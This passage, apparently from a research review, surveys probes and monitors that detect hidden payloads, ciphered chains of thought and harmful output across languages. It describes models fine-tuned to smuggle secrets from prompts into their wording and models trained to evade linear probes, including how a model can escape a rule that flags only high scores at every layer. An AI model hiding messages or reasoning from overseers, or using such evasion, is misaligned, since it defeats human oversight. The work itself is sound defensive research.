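On Phi-3.5, the probe separated encoding from ordinary answers perfectly but was useless for separating malicious encoding from harmless encoding. Its training examples only contrasted encoding with no encoding, so a harmless acrostic counts as a positive example.

The 0% for Qwen comes from 46 tasks with no alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%. In a separate, very small test, five harmless writing tasks with constraints, such as acrostic poems, averaged 0.76, and five explanations of encodings averaged 0.72, both far above the threshold. Malicious encoding averaged 0.81. Yet none of the 46 tasks, which also included acrostics and explanations, scored above 0.264. The wording of a task may strongly affect its score, and an operator shouldn't assume that Qwen is free of false alarms.

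Revankar and colleagues argue that the false-alarm rate reflects the model's own geometry, and that no linear probe could separate harmless from malicious encoding in Phi-3.5. Their evidence is a plot in which the two groups overlap, but the plot shows only two dimensions out of thousands, and the groups could be far apart in others. Training a new probe on both kinds of encoding would test the claim directly. On Mistral, adding 200 explanations of encodings to the calibration data cut false alarms from 18.8% to below 5%, so the threshold caused some of the false alarms there.

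Outside encoding tasks, the probe raised no alarms on 1,489 ordinary replies from four models or on 300 mathematics problems that required step-by-step reasoning. On Qwen2.5 7B, its scores also stayed below the threshold for foreign-language output, computer code and random-looking text. The probe evidently doesn't flag every departure from plain English, so a service with many Spanish or Hindi users wouldn't necessarily get many false alarms. For the same reason, the probe wouldn't help find a harmful reply written openly in Hindi.

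The threshold depends heavily on how the monitor prepares the activations. MIRAGE scales each activation to length one and then rescales each dimension. Without either step, the probe flagged 83% to 97% of ordinary text.

### Recovering a hidden payload

Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, tried to find out what a model is hiding. They consider a company that runs an open model on its own computers to keep its data private. Unknown to the company, someone has fine-tuned the model to take secrets from its prompts and hide them in the wording of its replies. Anyone who sees the published replies and knows the key can read the secrets. In the experiments, each secret was four letters long, and the choice of each output token carried one bit. Depending on the training and the hiding scheme, someone with the key could recover the complete secret from between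 17% and 78% of the replies by 8-billion-parameter models, on prompts similar to those used in training.

Comparing such a model's word choices with those of the original model isn't enough to expose it, because harmless fine-tuning changes them too. One measure of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the new next-token probabilities $Q$ and the original ones $P$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P) = \sum_t Q(t)\ln\frac{Q(t)}{P(t)}.$$

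In the paper's example, the original model gives its favourite next token a probability of 0.5, and the token needed for the hidden message has a probability of 0.3. The smallest change that makes them equally likely is to set both probabilities to $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.387$ and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to one. The divergence from the original distribution is only about 0.026, much less than fine-tuning normally causes. Westphal and colleagues use this figure to argue that ten bits per token could go unnoticed, but the example assumes that the needed token is always the second most likely. With ten bits there are 1,024 possible values to send, and the needed token would usually be much less likely than that, so the argument is convincing for one bit per token but weak for ten.

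The researchers therefore looked at activations. They put 1,000 known secrets into prompts, recorded the activations while the model replied, and trained probes on 800 of the cases to predict the secret in the other 200. How much a defender has to know depends on the type of probe:

- A bit probe predicts each hidden bit, which requires knowing how the scheme turns a secret into bits.
- A payload probe predicts a vector that represents the secret's letters, without using the scheme. Its score is the cosine similarity between the predicted vector and the true one.

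In both cases the defender also needs the model's activations, an untouched copy of the original model, and a good guess about what kind of secret triggers the hiding. The untouched copy is essential because the secret appears in the prompt, which even an honest model represents, so a probe can recover something about the secret from any model. The evidence of hiding is that a probe recovers more from the suspect model's activations than from the untouched copy's.

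At the final layer, probes for the hidden bits were usually 95% to 100% accurate on the fine-tuned models and about 60% accurate on the originals. This result is less informative than it looks because the final layer's activation determines the next token. In a model that hides messages successfully, that token carries the bit, so the bit must be present at that layer. A defender who knew the complete scheme could read the bit from the text without a probe.

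The payload probes provide better evidence, because a defender could use them without knowing the scheme. They recovered more about the secret from the fine-tuned models than from the originals in nearly all settings, although the difference was less clear for a Ministral model in which the attacker had retrained all the weights. For one Llama model that had also received ordinary training to preserve its general abilities, the cosine rose from 0.18 to 0.51. From a cosine of 0.51, an auditor would know that the secret was influencing the reply but couldn't necessarily read it, let alone decide whether a longer hidden message was harmful.

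Westphal and colleagues then scrambled the payload so that nobody could recover the secret from the replies. With one scrambling scheme, the payload probe's cosine still rose from 0.34 to between 0.42 and 0.49 in Llama. In Ministral it rose from 0.25 to 0.51 with one method of fine-tuning but fell to 0.22 with the other. Bit probes detected the scrambled payload in only three of eight tests. So activations can show that a secret is influencing a reply even when the secret can't be recovered from the text, but not reliably in every model.

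### Models trained to evade the probes

An attacker who knows about a probe may try to avoid it. Revankar and colleagues tried 120 prompts designed to make Qwen2.5 7B leak a credential without setting off MIRAGE, and none succeeded. But the model encoded the credential correctly in only six attempts, so only those six tested whether the probe would miss a leak. In separate tests, they optimised the prompt directly against the probe, which suppressed the signal but also destroyed the encoding.

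An attacker who can retrain the model has much more power, as Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) show in *Now You (Still) See Me*. They fine-tuned five open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters to hide four-character secrets. The models got about 97% of the bits right and the whole secret right in 38% to 62% of replies. (If errors were independent, 97% accuracy on each of 32 bits would give $0.97^{32} \approx 38\%$.)

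The researchers used two detectors, a linear payload probe and a small neural network with the same task. They ran both on the untouched model to get the scores an honest model would produce, and set a threshold at each layer that 5% of those scores exceeded. A detector had caught a model only if the model's scores passed the threshold at every layer they checked. Each detector caught four of the five models, but they missed different ones.

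The researchers then continued training the models, rewarding them for hiding secrets accurately and penalising them whenever a linear probe could recover the secret. They refitted the probe repeatedly so that the models couldn't succeed by evading one fixed version. After this training, neither the linear probe nor the neural-network probe detected any of the five models, even though the neural-network probe hadn't been used in the training. The models also became better at hiding secrets, and hid the whole secret correctly in 58% to 79% of replies. Their average scores on six standard ability tests were 1 to 8 percentage points below those of the original models.

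The detection rule flagged a model only if it scored high at every layer checked, so a model could escape by looking normal at just one. Flagging any model that scores high at one or more layers might still catch some of the models that escape this way, but it would also raise more false alarms.

The paper also explains how a model can make a secret hard to find but still use it. Suppose that a secret bit is 0 or 1, that some incidental feature of the prompt's wording is also 0 or 1, and that one part of the model's activations records only whether the two match. A probe without access to the wording gets no information about the secret from that part, but the model can combine it with the wording to recover the bit. If every prompt has the same wording, a match always means the same value, so a probe can read the secret from that part alone.

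This reasoning leads to a lower bound. Let $S$ be the secret, $C$ the visible content of the reply, and $R$ the part of the activations that doesn't simply reflect incidental wording. If at most $\eta$ bits of variation in wording remain, and at most $\delta$ bits of the secret remain uncertain given the model's full activations, then

$$I(S; R \mid C) \ge H(S \mid C) - \eta - \delta,$$

where $H$ measures uncertainty in bits and $I$ the information that $R$ contains about the secret. A random string of four printable characters has $\log_2 95^4 \approx 26$ bits of uncertainty. If the wording varied by only 10 bits and the model transmitted the secret perfectly, at least 16 bits would have to be present in $R$. The bound doesn't guarantee that a simple probe can find them, since information can be present in a form that is hard to extract.

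The simple probes detected the hidden secret when the researchers replaced the varied test prompts with up to 2,000 versions of one template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", changing only the two blanks. As the share of template prompts grew, the probes recovered more of the secret from the evasive models, until both probes could again distinguish all five from the originals. The evasive models were still hiding whole secrets correctly in 52% to 77% of replies. Using an identical prompt every time would weaken the test, because even an untouched model then reveals a lot about the secret.

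Westphal and colleagues' test suits an audit before deployment, when the defender can choose the prompts and plant the secrets. It isn't suited to monitoring ordinary conversations, where the wording varies and nobody knows the secret in advance. Its thresholds also came from untouched models, whereas most models a company would want to audit have had some fine-tuning. Training a model to quote account numbers accurately, for instance, might make strings from the prompt easier to recover even if the model isn't hiding anything. Researchers could measure the audit's false positive rate by fine-tuning a second copy of the model on ordinary answers to the same prompts and running the same probes on it.

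## Reading a model's encoded reasoning from its middle layers

Reasoning models write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour, but the monitoring would fail if a model reasoned in a cipher that the monitor couldn't decode. The model would still have to use its earlier steps to produce later ones, so their meaning should be somewhere in its activations. Fang and Marks tried to read that meaning from the activations, in the most direct test so far on encoded text written by a model.

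### A model that reasons in ROT-13

Prompting had failed to make open models write ROT-13, so Fang and Marks trained one to do it. They collected responses to ordinary chatbot prompts from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a reasoning model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers. They converted the reasoning in each response into ROT-13 and left the answer in English. After they fine-tuned the model on 85,500 of these examples, it reasoned in ROT-13 and answered in English.

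They tested it on 50 questions that each require two intermediate steps. One asks for the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. The model has to identify Sally Ride and then California before it can answer "Sacramento", and it writes those names in its reasoning as "Fnyyl Evqr" and "Pnyvsbeavn".

The reasoning, once converted back into English, contained the right person's name in 73.5% of cases and the right state in 83.7%, allowing for some misspelling. The final answer was right 72% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote most of the questions, and at least eight of the 50 entries in the answer key are wrong, so these figures are rough. For example, the key gives Ken Kesey's birthplace as Oregon, but he was born in Colorado. The errors don't affect the decoding results, which depend on what the model wrote and not on whether it was true.

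### English words underneath the cipher

Fang and Marks applied the logit lens, which converts a layer's activation into probabilities for words, at every layer. As the model wrote each ciphered word of its reasoning, they measured the probability the lens assigned to that word's English translation. The average probability was highest around layer 58.

Layer 58 is within the range where Wendler and colleagues found that English words ranked highest as Llama 2, which also has 80 layers, translated French into Chinese. The ROT-13 model seems to treat the cipher much like another output language, using English in the middle layers and converting it to ROT-13 near the end.

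### Rebuilding a transcript without the key

If the English words are there, a monitor could in principle recover the whole chain of thought without knowing the cipher. Fang and Marks built a pipeline to do this:

1. Apply the lens at layer 58 to every token of the reasoning and write down the most likely word each time, dropping repeats.
2. Discard words whose scores fall below a threshold.
3. Give the resulting string to a small Llama model, describe it as a corrupted transcript, and ask for a legible version.

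A larger Llama model then compared the result with the true reasoning and graded the similarity from 0 to 10. Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over layers 54 to 62 made little difference, but discarding low-scoring words helped significantly.

The Sally Ride question shows what the pipeline gets right and wrong:

| True reasoning, in English | Words from layer 58 | Reconstruction |
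|---|---|---|
| "I remember hearing about Sally Ride, right?" | "hearing about Ride right" | "I'm thinking of Sally Ride, right?" |
| "I think she went up in the 1980s." | "she 198 s somewhere" | "She was born in 1951" |
| "I'm not entirely sure, but I believe she was born in California." | "sure believe she born somewhere ifornia" | "I'm pretty sure she was born in California" |
| "So, the answer should be Sacramento." | "answer should Sacramento" | "Sally Ride was born in Sacramento, California." |

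The last column shows what the model was reasoning about and roughly how. But the birth year appears nowhere in the true reasoning, so the paraphrasing model presumably supplied it from its own knowledge. It also turned the capital of Ride's home state into her birthplace. The lens itself dropped the "not" from "not entirely sure", although it kept the word elsewhere. The omission is harmless here, but a monitor often has to distinguish "I should delete the logs" from "I should not delete the logs".

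Another example is harder to classify. The question was about the Secretary of State in 2009, and the model's written reasoning mentions only Hillary Clinton. Several times, the lens produced the fragment "Cond", which the paraphrasing model expanded into Condoleezza Rice, who held the office until January of that year. The fragment may be noise, or it may be an alternative that the model represented but never wrote down. If it was an alternative, the activations contained information that even a perfect decoding of the text would have missed. Either way, the grader would count Rice as an error.

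The pipeline needs neither the key nor the original model. Fang and Marks call it fully unsupervised, which is slightly generous because they picked layer 58 by comparing the lens's output with the true English. A defender could probably choose a layer almost as well by eye, since the published output from layer 60 is recognizable as broken English and most of the output from layer 40 is not.

### Probes built from English names

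The paper's appendix describes a second method that is closer to ordinary activation monitoring. For each intermediate concept, such as "Sally Ride", Fang and Marks recorded the model's activation at the end of the English name and subtracted activations for random words. They then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting vector and the model's activations throughout the ciphered reasoning.

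The similarity rose where the ciphered text discussed the concept, and it was higher there than for a randomly chosen concept. So a vector built only from plain English can respond to the right part of a text the model is writing in cipher. The general topic of the question can't fully explain this, because the similarity peaks near the mentions of the concept.

The difference from the random control was largest around layer 20, while the lens worked best around layer 58. Both results can hold because a probe can use parts of an activation that the lens misses. An operator who used the lens to choose a layer for a probe could therefore choose one that is far too late.

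This is still an easy test. The control was a random concept rather than a similar one, such as another astronaut, and Fang and Marks set no threshold for raising an alarm. The questions were in plain English and about state capitals. The test doesn't show whether a harm probe would do as well on ciphered reasoning about a weapon, though He and colleagues' results on ciphered conversations are encouraging.

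### Codes that nobody designed

The main reservation, which Fang and Marks raise themselves, concerns how the model learned its code. They used low-rank fine-tuning, which leaves each weight matrix $W$ in place and adds a small correction:

$$W' = W + BA.$$

Here $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, the correction has $2 \times 8 \times 8192 = 131{,}072$ adjustable numbers, about 0.2% of the 67 million in the original. The training examples were also the model's own English reasoning, converted letter by letter. Under those conditions, the easiest thing to learn may be to keep reasoning in English and add a conversion step at the end. The matrix that the lens uses to turn activations into words didn't change.

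A model that developed a code on its own would probably do so during reinforcement learning, in which it tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that earn a reward. If the reward depends only on the final answer, nothing keeps the reasoning legible, and it might drift into a compressed private notation that was never translated from English. Fang and Marks warn that such a code might not map easily onto English and that the model's internal states might also be less aligned with English.

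The lens could then fail even if the model's representations were still meaningful, as it mostly did on the middle layers of the multilingual model BLOOM. Probes might work better because they don't depend on the vocabulary. If the model instead uses steganography, hiding a message in its choice of ordinary English words, the lens will probably show only ordinary words.

### How well models reason in cipher

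Encoded reasoning is dangerous only if it helps the model. *investigating encoded reasoning in llms*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes experiments that required models to write their reasoning in a constrained form. If the models had been translating useful reasoning into that form, meaningful transcripts should have been common and associated with better answers. The experiments found little evidence of either. The post tentatively suggests that meeting the constraint takes computation away from solving the problem, and that stranger constraints take away more.

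Fang and Marks' model fits this only loosely. It reasoned in ROT-13 well enough to answer most questions, but it needed a lot of training, and the questions were easy. They also don't report the original model's score when reasoning in English, so the 72% doesn't show how much the cipher lowered the score.

Models handle ciphers a little better when they only have to read them. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) tested six models on tasks rewritten with substitution ciphers that the models had to work out from examples in the prompt. The models did better when the substitution was reversible than when it wasn't, which suggests they were deciphering the text to some extent. The advantage was small but appeared on all four datasets, and the paper also found signs of decoding inside the models.

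None of these results measures how well the strongest models of late 2026 reason in cipher, but those models have clearly become better at reasoning without writing anything down. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning in its chain of thought. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can reason without writing has less need of a cipher. The ROT-13 pipeline would also have less to decode, since the model may not write a ciphered word for each step.

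Some newer lenses target this kind of unwritten reasoning. Anthropic's Jacobian lens reads out concepts at middle layers by averaging how small changes in activations affect later computation. In the October 2026 *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that gives less weight to groups of activations that produce poor readouts. In their tests, it revealed a model's intermediate steps more reliably.

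### Tools that translate activations into text

A lens produces single words. A natural language autoencoder produces whole sentences, which makes it a more ambitious way to read a model's internal state. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built them from two copies of the model they wanted to study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation $h$ and writes a short English explanation $z$. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for making

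$$\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2$$

small, where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. The finished autoencoders accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations of three Claude models.

The method needs no labels, so it can find things nobody thought to look for. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI agent to find out why a deliberately misaligned model misbehaved. With an autoencoder, the agent could find the root cause without seeing the model's training data.

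The training objective doesn't require the explanations to be true, and many of their details aren't. For instance, an explanation of a text on Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Explanations were more reliable on general themes than on specifics, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also more reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased, and proposed a different training signal to limit them. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims by extending the method, in some cases to draw on several layers and token positions. They also found that long training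 can make the tools worse at some auditing tasks.

The tools could develop a code of their own, because the reconstructor can use explanations that a person can't understand. In some early runs, the explanations became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both copies on ordinary summaries. Paraphrasing the finished explanations or translating them into French then made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information was in their plain meaning.

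Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much the explanations would help a monitor. For each of about 95 chatbot conversations per model, a judge had to pick out a true account from rivals with one or two details changed. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the evidence delivers:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}},$$

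where the floor is the judge's score when it reads evidence from the wrong conversation. With a floor of 0.5, for example, a gain of 12% would mean a score of 0.56.

| Evidence given to the judge | Gain |
|---|---|
| Transcript of the conversation | 92% to 100% |
| Autoencoder's explanation, Gemma 3 12B | About 25% |
| Activation Oracle's answer | 19% |
| Autoencoder's explanation, Qwen2.5 7B | 12% |
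| Words from the logit lens | At most 7% |

An Activation Oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The low figure for the logit lens and the higher ROT-13 results come from different tasks. Denamganaï's judge saw words from a single activation and had to catch one wrong detail, whereas Fang and Marks read the whole chain of thought token by token and graded overall similarity.

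A legible transcript is far more useful to a monitor than the explanations are. When the reasoning is in cipher, the transcript may be useless, and even a gain of 12% would then be useful if it persisted under the cipher. Denamganaï also tested whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer, which the transcript doesn't settle. A linear probe could detect this in the activations, but the explanations never mentioned the hint. A probe aimed at a known danger can therefore detect it even when a general description omits it.

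Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools of this kind, but Lindsey judges them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Translation tools on text that isn't plain English

No known test has applied an autoencoder or an Activation Oracle to ciphered reasoning. There is some reason to expect partial success on a model like Fang and Marks', because Anthropic's main autoencoders read activations two-thirds of the way through a model. In an 80-layer model, that would be about layer 53, near where the lens worked best.

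The closest evidence on other languages comes from early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five cases, one each in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. The autoencoder's explanations mentioned the language of the response well before the model wrote in it, and rarely mentioned any other foreign language. In the Russian case, they suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in the original language. The study didn't measure how accurately the autoencoder could describe what the model then wrote in the other language.

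*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (Feng, 2026) comes closer to a comparison across languages. Feng trained a model to take a direction in another model's activations and write example text that strongly activates it. On most of the languages and subject areas held out for testing, this worked better than searching 10 million tokens of existing text for examples. An operator can also check each example by running it through the original model and measuring the activation, which isn't possible with an autoencoder's descriptions of a model's reasoning. But these examples show only what the direction responds to, and a monitor for encoded reasoning would also have to recover what the model said.

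## Testing a monitor that watches output in several languages and encodings

Anthropic and Google have published detailed accounts of the probes they built to monitor their own chatbots. These probes score each token much as research probes do, but a deployed monitor also has to combine thousands of token scores into one decision, sometimes while the model is still writing. How it combines them affects how well it handles other languages and encodings, but neither company's paper includes results for these.

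### Scoring tokens and smoothing the scores

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a monitor for Anthropic's Claude models that looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each token $t$, the probe joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and computes an ordinary linear score $z_t$, which is positive when the probe rates harm as more likely than not. Because a single token can score high by accident, the researchers average the scores of the last $M$ tokens during training:

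$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}.$$

A window of about 16 tokens worked best. In a 16-token window, a single token scoring 8 among tokens scoring 0 raises the average only to 0.5, while 16 consecutive tokens scoring 8 raise it to 8.

The training labels cause another difficulty, because each label describes a whole conversation. A conversation about a weapon may open with a harmless greeting, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for giving that greeting a low score. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the error at each token by

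$$\omega_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}.$$

If a conversation had only two windows, with averages of −3 and 3, the second would get 99.75% of the weight. The probe then incurs almost no penalty for scoring the greeting as harmless, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation. Smoothing and weighting together stopped more attacks than either did alone.

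When the monitor is running, it uses a moving average instead of a window:

$$e_t = \alpha z_t + (1-\alpha)\,e_{t-1}.$$

This gives recent tokens the most weight and requires the monitor to store only one number between tokens.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. The researchers' preferred probe slides a window of ten tokens along the prompt, takes a weighted average in each position, and keeps the highest one:

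$$\text{score} = \max_t \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} a_j}.$$

Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $a_j$ is a positive weight that the probe also computes from the activation. The full probe adds up the results from ten such sets of scores and weights.

A window with a fixed number of tokens covers less text in some languages than in others. At 1.2 tokens per word, 16 tokens hold about 13 words. Amharic takes roughly 5.2 tokens per word in Qwen's tokenizer, so the same window holds about three. An encoding that spells words out letter by letter could reduce that to one word. The average over the window includes less context in these cases and may be noisier. The same reply also takes more tokens, which adds to the risk of a false alarm. An operator could lengthen the window for such languages, but neither paper tests this.

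### What the production tests covered

The Gemini researchers concentrated on long prompts. They trained most of their probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or within large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. A probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt fails at this length. If the request's 50 tokens each scored 10 and the other 900,000 scored 0, the average would be about 0.0006, while a ten-token window inside the request would still average 10.

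The table compares three ways of combining token scores. The first two use a linear probe, and the third is the preferred probe, which also processes each activation with a small neural network.

| Test | Average of all tokens | Highest moving average | Highest ten-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short harmful requests missed | 13.7% | 11.4% | 8.6% |
| Long harmful prompts missed | 99.1% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
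| Harmful conversations of several turns missed | 63.3% | 5.4% | 26.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 13.6% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security conversations of several turns flagged | 8.2% | 75.4% | 11.5% |

The moving average missed the fewest long prompts but flagged three-quarters of the harmless conversations about security. The ten-token window offers a better balance, although it missed a quarter of the harmful conversations and 42% of requests that another model had rewritten as stories.

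These results suggest that a probe may not transfer to a new form of text. Surrounding a request with code leaves the request unchanged and in English, yet one probe went from missing one request in seven to missing nearly all of them. Training on long prompts also worked, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A better way of combining scores achieved similar results without the extra cost. Fixing the problem for a new language may be harder, because changing how scores are combined can't restore a signal that is weak at every token.

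The Gemini probes process only prompts, so Cunningham and colleagues' monitor, which also processes the reply as the model writes it, is more relevant to encoded output. They tested their probe on about 7,000 conversations in which people had tried to get weapons information from a model, each cut to at most 20,000 tokens. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. At that threshold, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded.

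Some people who attacked Anthropic's earlier systems got the model to disguise its replies, for instance by replacing the names of chemicals with innocent words. The final system combines the probe with a text classifier. In a later contest, participants made about 198,000 attempts to break it and found only one serious weakness. This is encouraging evidence about attacks in general, but Cunningham and colleagues don't break the attempts down by language or encoding. It is unclear how often anyone tried a cipher, or whether the probe or the text classifier would have caught it.

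### Signals that fade before the last token

Combining scores from many tokens matters because a probe can lose the signal before the prompt ends, as Doda's probes did with requests wrapped in role play. Widening the probes from 64 to 1,024 dimensions didn't solve the problem. The detection rate rose from 72% to 78% in Llama, stayed almost unchanged in Mistral, and fell from 64% to 56% in OLMo 3.

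The geometry helps explain why. Doda took the average difference between the missed prompts and ordinary harmless ones and measured how much of it lay in directions the probe could read. Only 2% to 4% of its squared length did. At the final token, the wrapped requests still differed from harmless prompts, but mostly in directions the probe had not learned to use.

Taking the highest score of any single token overcorrected, giving harmless prompts scores that were too high. In Llama, harmless prompts from XSTest had an average final score of 0.229 but an average highest score of 0.998. Averaging over a window might help if these high scores are isolated spikes, but Doda didn't test that.

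A missed signal has greater consequences in a cascade, where a probe that uses little compute decides which conversations a more compute-intensive monitor will examine. In the design that Doda studied, the second stage never runs if the probe doesn't flag anything. Cunningham and colleagues' system is also a cascade. During a month of Claude traffic, its probe passed about 5.5% of conversations to a text classifier, and the two together would have refused 0.05%. This saves a great deal of computation, but if harmful conversations in Amharic scored too low to be among the 5.5%, the text classifier would never receive them, however well it could classify Amharic. A test should therefore measure how much harmful text the first stage passes on in each language, as well as how the whole system performs.

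### Harmful requests with safe replies

An output monitor should respond to what the model writes rather than to the request, because a harmful request doesn't always lead to a harmful reply. *Latent Safety Probes* gives the example of a request for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, which Llama 3.1 8B refused. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests correctly gave it a high score, 0.998. A second probe, trained to predict unsafe replies, correctly gave it a low score, 0.069.

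The second type of probe worked well in English. It read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and had an AUROC of 0.983 on Llama and 0.889 to 0.938 on three other models. Its AUROC among harmful requests alone was 0.973 on Llama and 0.810 to 0.898 on the others, so it must have been doing more than recognising harmful requests. The researchers kept all copies of a request on the same side of the split between training and test data, so the probe couldn't succeed by remembering requests.

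The models in this experiment always chose the most probable next token, so the prompt completely determined the reply. This made their replies easier to predict than those of a chatbot that samples its words at random.

An earlier experiment in the same paper compared several reading positions, including the last token of the prompt, the first token of the reply, and the average of the reply's first eight tokens. Moving from the best prompt position to the best reply position changed the AUROC for unsafe behaviour by between −0.003 and +0.009 in the three models with repeated runs. In Gemma, which had a single run, it rose by 0.033 or 0.059, depending on how the researchers trained the probe.

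This result suggests that the start of an English reply adds little to what a probe can learn from the prompt. Reading the reply may still be necessary, because eight tokens are often enough for "I can't help with that" in English but might cover only one or two words in Amharic, and a reply can turn harmful much later. The experiment also had flaws that the researchers corrected in the later one, including item numbers in the prompts that correlated with the labels.

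### Requests that mix languages

The same paper tested harm probes on requests that mixed English with another language. The average AUROC across four models was 0.503, which is no better than guessing. The researchers then retrained the probes on ten languages, with 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless examples in each, and the average fell to 0.497.

This result is weak evidence against the advice to train probes on several languages, because the probes also failed on the English part of the test, with AUROCs between 0.474 and 0.576. Mixing languages can't easily explain a failure in English, particularly since similar probes recognised harmful requests almost perfectly elsewhere in the paper. The prompts or their labels, which came from a guard model, are a more likely cause.

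The changes in individual models were unstable too. Retraining raised Mistral's AUROC by 0.033 in one run and lowered it by 0.034 in another. According to the paper, the test doesn't measure robustness to full translation. The result shows that adding languages to the training data doesn't guarantee an improvement, but it gives little evidence about why these probes failed. A test of a multilingual monitor should include the same examples in plain English, so that a fault in the data isn't mistaken for a failure to transfer.

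### Building the test set

A good test starts by checking whether the model can use the language or encoding. For a monitor of output, that means asking the model ordinary questions, having it answer in that language or encoding, and decoding the answers. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar for two attacks that scrambled both requests and replies. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. The questions had four possible answers, so the second result is not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

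If the model can't write meaningful text in a cipher, a probe that doesn't fire hasn't failed, and testers should record the cipher as unusable instead of safe. They should repeat the check for each new model, because a later one may be able to use the cipher.

The next step is to collect harmless text in the same form, with the same instructions around it, so that a monitor can't get a perfect score by flagging every cipher. Some of these examples should be hard negatives, harmless text that resembles harmful text, written by native speakers of each language. In English, the Gemini researchers' preferred probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security. When they set the threshold, they weighted false alarms on ordinary prompts 25 times as heavily, because ordinary prompts are far more common. An operator can set thresholds this way in other languages,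 but only after measuring the two rates separately.

This test does not measure resistance to deliberate evasion, so a probe that passes can still fail against someone who optimises an attack to defeat it.

### How many harmless examples a threshold needs

Each language and encoding needs its own threshold, because the monitor's scores can shift even when it still ranks harmful replies above harmless ones well. An overall false-alarm rate can hide this shift. If 2% of a service's replies were in Swahili, and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of those and 0.03% of all others, the overall rate would be only about 0.05%, even though Swahili speakers would get false alarms about 33 times as often as everyone else.

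The number of harmless examples limits how low a false-alarm rate a test can establish. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no alarms in $n$ independent examples is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a monitor raises no alarms on 300 harmless Swahili replies, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 0.99%. An operator can then be fairly confident that the true rate is below about 1%, but not that it is close to zero.

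Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses the same relationship to work out how many harmless examples an operator needs before setting a threshold:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Harmless examples needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 |

These numbers are minimums, and they require the operator to set the threshold at the highest harmless score. One odd example could then push the threshold so high that the monitor catches very little. Allowing one harmless example above the threshold raises the number of harmless examples needed for a 1% rate from 299 to 473.

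Most of the multilingual studies have too few harmless examples to establish the false-alarm rates that companies use. To establish a rate of 0.05% in ten languages, an operator would need almost 60,000 harmless replies in total. For a low-resource language, it may be more realistic to accept a weaker guarantee and send alarms to a human reviewer instead of blocking replies automatically.

The examples also have to be independent. Ten paraphrases of each of 30 requests give much less information than 300 separate requests, and the tokens of one long reply don't count as separate examples. The false-alarm rate should be calculated per item the operator would have to review, which is usually a whole reply or task.

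A threshold can be poor even when it is set on enough examples. Gao tested probes on an AI agent that encountered malicious instructions while using tools, and set thresholds on 100 separate harmless cases. Two monitors set to allow at most 10% false alarms had rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases, most likely because those cases differed from the ones used to set the threshold. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of 38 harmful cases at its 5% false-alarm threshold. These two results measure slightly different things, because the AUROC was calculated on the agent's individual attempts, while the threshold was applied to the highest score in a group of up to ten.

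The number of harmful examples also limits how precisely a test can measure the catch rate. If a monitor catches 80 of 100 harmful replies, the true rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%. In a test of that size, a difference of five percentage points between two languages would be very weak evidence that the monitor works better in one of them.

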